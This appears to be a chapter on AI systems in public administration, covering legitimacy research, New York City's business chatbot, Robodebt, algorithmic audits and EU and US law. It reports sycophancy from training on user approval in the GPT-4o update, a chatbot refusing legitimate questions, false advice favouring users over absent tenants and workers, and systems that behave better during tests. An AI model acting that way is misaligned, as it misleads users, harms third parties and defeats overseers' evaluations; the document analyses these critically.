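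*Norms, normativity and the legitimacy of justice institutions* (Jackson, 2018) offers some reasons for such differences. Worries about crime, corruption and ineffective policing can crowd out people's concern for fair process, as can a history of oppression by the state. For example, someone who has called the police three times without anyone coming probably cares less about officers' manners than someone who expects them to come.

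These surveys show only correlations. *Determinants of satisfaction with police in a developing country* (2019) provides better evidence about causes. In this experiment in Accra, researchers gave residents descriptions of police encounters and randomly varied how well the officer treated people, whether there was a bribe and whether the police caught the offender. Good treatment, the absence of a bribe and catching the offender each increased satisfaction. But in some situations, a bribe or a failure to catch the offender could cancel out any benefit of good treatment. The researchers measured satisfaction with an imaginary encounter, which is quite different from believing that the police have a right to be obeyed.

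Even measuring that belief is difficult. American surveys usually include questions about both trust and a duty to obey, but *Public Cooperation with the Police in Ghana* (Tankebe, 2009) found no statistically significant relationship between the two among Accra residents. People may feel they have to obey police they distrust, perhaps because they fear them. An agency that used an American questionnaire elsewhere could therefore mistake fear for support.

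None of this research concerns software. If the results carry over, an AI administrator can't rely on considerate letters to make up for leaving people unprotected, especially where people already doubt that the state works.

### Training on approval

A system can also neglect people by telling them what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

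OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A landlord asks whether he may turn away tenants who would pay with a housing voucher, and the true answer is no. The main signal gives the true answer 8 points and a pleasing but false one 5. Landlords' ratings give the true answer 3 points and the false one 9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the false answer scores higher when

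5(1 − *w*) + 9*w* > 8(1 − *w*) + 3*w*

which means when *w* is more than one third. Below that, the ratings do no harm in this case and may help elsewhere, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Above it, training favours the false answer even though most of the score may still come from the main signal.

OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

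Public agencies would face a further difficulty if they trained their systems on users' ratings. ChatGPT's users were mostly rating advice to themselves, so a user who followed bad advice might at least discover the mistake. But when a landlord asks about vouchers, the person with the most to lose is a tenant, who isn't part of the conversation and can't rate the answer.

### New York City's business chatbot

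New York City launched a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. It only gave information, so it was not an AI administrator, but the rules it described protect workers, tenants and customers. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the chatbot said that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers. These claims were wrong, though the rule on vouchers has rare exceptions.

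Each of these answers favoured the kind of person the chatbot was meant to serve and disadvantaged someone else. Neither The Markup nor the city's auditors traced the errors to training on approval, and a model may simply get the law wrong. But a business owner who received the false answer about tips would have had little reason to complain.

Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city left the chatbot online after its errors became public. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it, and officials added a warning against using its answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it still answered yes.

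The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would take, but this created a different problem. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot sometimes refused questions it should have answered, including some about business licences and cash assistance. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed one when auditors put the words in a more standard order. The auditors warned that this could particularly affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language. Refusing more questions may reduce the number of false statements a chatbot makes, but it also means the chatbot helps fewer people.

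The audit also shows how an agency can count silence as approval. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 50 of them gave negative feedback. The technology office said that negative feedback hovered around 2.25 per cent of all responses, which is roughly 50 out of 2,200. The auditors objected that this treats everyone who didn't respond as satisfied. Of those who did respond, 71 per cent were dissatisfied, though that figure may overstate dissatisfaction because annoyed users are often the most likely to click.

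The office similarly claimed that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate, but its calculation left out some of the questions people had asked. When the auditors counted them all, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8 to 92.7 per cent.

The city dropped the chatbot during a search for budget savings. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of Mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had read about the errors and suggested cutting it. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports of unlawful advice.

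### Can good procedure leave power untouched?

Some critics think procedural safeguards distract people from what a government does with its power. In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute (2023) argues that audits, transparency and due process let governments and companies appear to regulate AI without prohibiting anything. Her examples include courts that required procedural safeguards instead of deciding whether state surveillance was necessary and proportionate. Like MacCoun, she worries that fair procedures can make harmful policies seem legitimate.

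Much of her chapter is about the power of AI companies and the exploitation of workers and resources in poorer countries. She wants binding obligations on those companies, legal bans on some practices, and higher taxes. But her criticism also applies to neglect by public agencies. The housing inspectorate could send every tenant a reference number, publish its methods and explain each delay without making anyone repair a boiler.

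Zalnieriute accepts that safeguards can make automated decisions more accurate, consistent, reliable and fair. A stronger defence of procedure is that legal limits need procedures to enforce them. Robodebt continued for years although it conflicted with existing law and tribunal members had ruled against averaging in unpublished decisions. Another law against averaging might have failed in the same way. Two procedural reforms, publishing the rulings and requiring the agency to follow or appeal them, could have stopped the scheme much earlier.

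Procedure can also force an agency to act. A legislature could give a tenant the right to a decision within 14 days, and let her ask an outside body to order an inspection if the agency missed the deadline. This would be far more useful to her than a right to an explanation, because it could get her boiler repaired. Zalnieriute's criticism is strongest against safeguards that can't change what an agency does.

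Even a powerful right helps only people who know about it and dare to use it. So an agency also needs a duty to enforce the rule when nobody complains, for example by carrying out a minimum number of inspections, and enough money to do it.

### Victims who don't complain

Neglect is hard to correct because it produces fewer identifiable people with a complaint than coercion does. Suppose boiler inspections would prevent five poisonings a year but also lead to 20 mistaken repair orders. Each of the 20 landlords would have a letter addressed to him, a repair bill and a reason to appeal. If the agency cancelled the inspections, nobody could predict which five tenants would be poisoned, and afterwards those tenants would struggle to prove that an inspector would have visited their buildings and found the faults.

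A system scored on complaints would therefore learn mostly from the landlords. It might receive 20 complaints if it acted and none if it didn't, even though the tenants' injuries were much worse than the landlords' losses.

The legal system has a similar bias. Robodebt's victims could bring a class action because the government had sent them demands and kept records of what they paid. An agency that fails to inspect buildings has no list of the people it failed to protect. US courts often don't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

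Some people may not know they have anything to complain about. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* describes a study of Peru's system for assessing household poverty and determining who can receive social support. The researchers, Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, argue that AI can change how a government decides who deserves help, partly because it has to turn complicated lives into data. A poor family wrongly classified as comfortable might never learn that it should have qualified.

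Someone usually has to look for these people or for the errors that harm them. In New York, reporters exposed the false advice about tips by questioning the chatbot themselves, without waiting for a waiter to find out why his employer had started keeping his tips.

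## Testing the administrator in use

Many of the people an AI administrator wrongs never complain, so the agency has to look for errors itself, and the figures it already collects can be misleading.

### What the usual figures miss

| Measure | How it can improve while the system gets worse | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | More people pay money they don't owe | Whether a random sample of payers owed the money |
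| Money recovered | The total includes money the agency will have to refund | Refunds and money still in dispute |
| Complaints | Complaining gets harder, or the agency stops enforcing the rule | Conditions in places nobody has complained about |
| Known violations left unaddressed | The agency stops looking for violations | What random inspections find |
| Surveys | Letters get friendlier, or people become afraid to criticize | How often what people say changes a decision |
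| Observed conduct | The system recognizes tests and behaves better during them | Records of ordinary cases |

Appeals are harder to interpret. Suppose a system imposes 10,000 penalties, 600 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly penalised, 120 appeal and all win. A further 188 people appeal penalties they deserved, and lose. The agency can truthfully report that it withdrew only 1.2 per cent of its penalties, and a critic that 39 per cent of appeals succeeded, but the error rate is 6 per cent. A falling reversal rate is also ambiguous, because the system may be making fewer mistakes or reviewers may have become more reluctant to overrule it.

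Successful appeals are more useful as clues. If most of the 120 people who won had two jobs and the software had misread their payslips, the agency can look for the other 480 among people with two jobs.

Observing conduct directly can reveal changes that surveys miss. In the three-city policing trial, observers saw police treat people more fairly, but residents' ratings of police fairness didn't reflect this. Testers can send an AI administrator invented cases through the same channel the public uses, changing the name or wording but not the facts. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Building Trust in AI through Justice* describes an audit in which a North Carolina legal aid chatbot sometimes gave inaccurate or contradictory information depending on how testers phrased their prompts.

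### Rechecking closed cases

The best way to estimate the error rate is to pick closed cases at random and decide them again. The sample must include people who paid without objecting. If reviewers recheck 400 penalties and find 24 wrongful ones, the estimate is 6 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases. Even if reviewers find no mistakes in 300 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1 per cent.

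The reviewer should start from the evidence, without seeing the system's decision, and contact the person or her employer where the records are unclear. Someone who only checked the arithmetic in a Robodebt file would often have found it correct, because the mistake was to use averages at all. The agency may also need to sample extra cases from small groups. If 2 per cent of claimants need an interpreter, a sample of 400 will include only about eight of them, too few to show whether the system treats them worse.

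To measure neglect, reviewers have to sample the cases where the system did nothing. A housing inspectorate could visit 200 buildings chosen at random. If it finds 30 dangerous boilers and its records list only five of them, the system is missing about five in six. For the Western Australian cameras, people would have to check a random sample of cleared images before the software deleted them. Some drivers would lose a little privacy, but without the check nobody can tell how many offences the software misses.

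### Why someone else should do the measuring

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care disabled people needed. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the system recorded an amputee as having no foot problems, and that severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or help to use the toilet. The residents who sued had lost an average of 43 per cent of their care.

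At the trial, the algorithm's designer checked one plaintiff's case by hand and found a mistake. Nobody at the department had noticed it before the lawsuit, which took hundreds of hours of legal work. The designer admitted there were probably other mistakes but offered no systematic way to find them.

Idaho's health and welfare agency knew that its software for allocating home care would leave up to 15 per cent of recipients without enough funding, but it never checked how many people this had happened to. More than 18 per cent of the records behind the software contained incomplete or unbelievable information.

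An agency has reasons not to look for such errors, since each one it finds may cost it money and embarrass whoever bought the system. The supplier has even less to gain from finding them. An agency may also lack the expertise to do so. The body that measures the system should therefore have its own budget and staff, choose the cases itself, see the original files and publish its findings without the agency's permission. The agency should be able to reply, since outsiders can misunderstand a complicated rule.

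The tests should also stay separate from the system's training. If developers train the system on the cases used to test it, a good score may show only that it has learned those cases. The independent body can tell the developers what kinds of mistake it found and use new cases for the next test.

### Running a randomized comparison

Rechecking cases shows how often the system is wrong, but not whether it changes anyone's behaviour. The agency needs a comparison group to find that out. For example, a tax office could test whether phoning people before penalizing them for a late return makes them more likely to file on time the following year. It could call a randomly chosen half of them, handle the rest as before, and compare the two groups a year later.

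Both groups must get everything the law entitles them to, so the office can test an extra call but can't withhold a compulsory hearing. It should publish its main measure in advance, so it can't later pick whichever result looks best. It should also recheck a sample of penalties in each group. Otherwise, a call that led people to pay money they didn't owe would look like a success.

How many people the trial needs depends on the size of the effect, given here as Cohen's *d*, the measure used for the policing trials. With *n* people in each group, chance typically shifts the measured difference by about √(2/*n*), its standard error. By convention, researchers want a test that reports a nonexistent effect only 5 per cent of the time and detects a real one 80 per cent of the time. For that, the real effect has to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*)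 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.8² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.18, like the Queensland script's effect on drivers' satisfaction, takes about 484 people in each group, while detecting one of 0.07, like its effect on compliance, takes about 3,200. A trial with 484 people in each group would miss the smaller effect about four times in five, so failing to detect it wouldn't show that the phone calls were useless.

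Small effects can still matter. If the calls raised the share of people who filed on time from 70 to 73 per cent, *d* would be just under 0.07, but among a million late filers there would be 30,000 more returns on time. To detect an effect of that size reliably, the office would need about 3,550 people in each group.

The trial needs more people if the agency assigns whole offices or districts instead of individuals. People who deal with the same office tend to resemble each other, so each additional person provides less new information. The agency should multiply *n* by

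1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of people in each office and *r*, from 0 to 1, measures how alike they are. With 50 people per office and an *r* of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. The 3,200 people in each group become about 6,300, or 127 offices.

Even a trial of that size provides little evidence about rare disasters. If one person in 1,000 loses her home after a penalty, a group of 3,200 will contain about three such people. A new procedure that doubled the risk would probably produce about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone should therefore investigate every case of serious harm individually.

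### Suspending the system and repaying people

An agency that waits for errors before deciding how many are too many will be tempted to tolerate whatever it finds. It can set a rule before the system starts work. For an agency that allows at most 5 per cent of penalties to be wrongful, the rule could be:

1. Each month, the independent body rechecks 400 penalties chosen at random.
2. If it finds 20 to 27 wrongful ones, it immediately rechecks another 1,200.
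3. If it finds 28 or more, or if the larger sample confirms that the rate is above 5 per cent, the system stops issuing penalties and the agency stops collecting them.
4. Whatever the count, a penalty method stops for everyone if a court or tribunal rejects it, or if the system has penalized someone it knew had complied.
5. The system restarts only after the independent body has tested the repair on new cases.

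A system with an error rate of 5 per cent would reach 28 errors by chance in about one month in 20. A system with a 10 per cent rate would reach 28 almost every month, but one with a 7 per cent rate would do so only about half the time, so the rule requires a larger sample after a borderline result. An agency whose penalties can cause people to lose their homes should set a much lower limit.

The agency that uses an AI administrator shouldn't control whether it gets shut off. In Arkansas, a federal judge barred the state agency from automating its home care decisions until it could explain them. A state judge later ordered the agency to stop using the algorithm because the agency hadn't followed the required procedure for making rules. The agency then tried to get around that order with an "emergency" rule, which the state judge called "deliberate and calculated disobedience".

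Suspending an AI administrator can also cause neglect. If a housing inspectorate switches off its software and does nothing else, the software's mistakes stop, but tenants also lose the protection it gave them. An agency therefore needs a plan for officials to take over urgent cases, and if it pays benefits, it should keep paying them at the last amount it properly established.

An agency should repay everyone harmed by the same mistake. In the example of the misread payslips, it would search its records for everyone with two jobs instead of refunding only the 120 people who had won appeals. It would refund the money with interest before anyone applied, cancel any later penalties that resulted from the first, and keep a payment only if it could show that the person had owed it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly recommends remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual result.

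The agency can usually work out refunds from its own payment records. Compensation for other harm, such as a lost home, needs more evidence about each case. Handling the two separately would let most people get their money back quickly. It might also avoid some of the overpayment that followed the Dutch scandal, where the government paid each family a large minimum sum. The agency could also hold the money it collects in a separate account until the independent body has rechecked a sample. Ministers would then be less likely to spend money that the agency might have to return.

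### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A national law can authorize such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, which should normally let the person state her case, contest the decision and have a human review it. The GDPR also requires agencies to tell people about these decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

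The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that decide who can receive or keep essential public benefits. Most of these duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR rules on fully automated decisions | 25 May 2018 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
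| Explaining a decision based on a high-risk system | 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |
| Human oversight, monitoring and notice for new high-risk systems in listed uses such as benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk systems that public authorities already use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

In the law, the last date, 2030, appears in a provision about systems already in use before the main rules begin. A welfare agency that launches a new system in 2028 would therefore be unwise to assume it has until 2030. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, omits this distinction and gives 2030 as the deadline for public authorities' high-risk systems in general.

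The European Union's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. It took effect in August 2026, but a claimant who relied on it today might fail because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Once people can use this right, it will fill a gap in the GDPR. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide, points out that the GDPR's Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions, whereas the new right also applies when a person takes part. An agency therefore couldn't avoid giving an explanation by adding an official who approves every decision.

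The European Commission's *Article 26* will require organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. An organization that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and inform the regulator. The article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require repayment.

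It also requires them to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Six months is short for an agency that may later have to trace the people it harmed. Under Robodebt, the government sometimes asked people about wages from five years earlier, and it was still settling claims long after it had stopped the scheme. For as long as an agency can enforce a debt or the person can challenge it, the agency should keep enough of the file to recheck the decision.

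The AI Act also gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights access to documents that regulators hold or can request from the agency. This would help an outside auditor, although there will presumably be far fewer documents before the high-risk duties begin.

### What US law requires

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, so people have mostly relied on the constitutional right to due process, which broadly requires the government to give people notice and a fair chance to object before taking away their liberty or property. The Idaho court found that the agency violated this right because its notices didn't explain the cuts, so people couldn't challenge them. The court urged regular testing and said the agency needed a robust appeals process to correct "inevitable errors".

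A Houston school district used a private company's algorithm to rate teachers and dismiss some with low scores. A court found a due process violation because teachers couldn't reproduce their scores to check them. The district had never verified or audited the system.

Calo and Citron conclude from such cases that an agency that can't explain or correct its own software has a weaker claim to decide at all. American legislatures give agencies power because agencies are supposed to have expertise and the flexibility to respond to individual circumstances, and such an agency has given up both. Calo and Citron would still have agencies adopt the technology where it improves their expertise and flexibility. They also warn that lawsuits have fixed some systems without changing the general practice. When they wrote, officials in New York were still using the algorithm that had failed in Arkansas.

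Federal agencies must also follow an April 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact even if an official oversees it. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a legal alert, lists the minimum practices, which include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight, and consistent remedies or appeals. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, but limited pilots are exempt and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

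The deadline passed on 3 April 2026 with mixed results, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two. The Department of Energy reclassified two high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them from the rules. Both were general office assistants, so the new label may well be right, but the agency was classifying its own systems. The memorandum doesn't bind state agencies such as those in Arkansas and Idaho.

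### Which kind of review people want

Laws and guidelines give more detail on whether people can appeal than on what an appeal should involve. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, notes that it is often unclear what people may contest. A claimant might think that the data are wrong, that the software applied the rule badly, or that the agency shouldn't have used software at all. An appeal that considers only whether the program ran as designed would ignore all three objections.

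Participants in the fairness experiments favoured hearings, and they preferred officials who used software but made their own decisions. This suggests that many people would want a human reviewer and a chance to explain themselves, but the evidence is indirect because participants were rating first decisions about strangers. Someone waiting for rent money might prefer a correct answer from software today to a conversation with an official in three months.

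An agency could let people choose between a quick automated recheck and a slower review by an official, with the right to go to the official if the recheck fails. Their choices would show which they preferred at each waiting time, but not which was more accurate, so the agency would also have to compare the results of both with independent rechecks.

### Scrutiny by citizens

People outside government can discover errors that no single appeal would reveal. In Arkansas, more than 150 people who had each seen only an unexplained cut asked a legal aid lawyer, Kevin De Liban, for help. He worked out what the algorithm was doing by comparing its code and handbook with their cases.

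Such comparisons are becoming easier. People can post a photograph of an absurd fine or share their letters in an online group, and AI tools can search hundreds of letters for the same mistake. Public criticism is also cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit, and officials often want to resolve an embarrassing case before it spreads. An agency can help by publishing its rules and appeal decisions in searchable form, with names removed.

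The cases that attract public attention aren't a representative sample. A funny photograph from a seatbelt fine issued for an empty seat will spread further than the story of a wrongly refused disability claim, and the claimant may not want strangers to know about her illness. The agency may also cancel the fine that drew attention and leave similar ones in place. A public complaint should prompt the independent body to draw a random sample of similar cases, including ones nobody has posted about.
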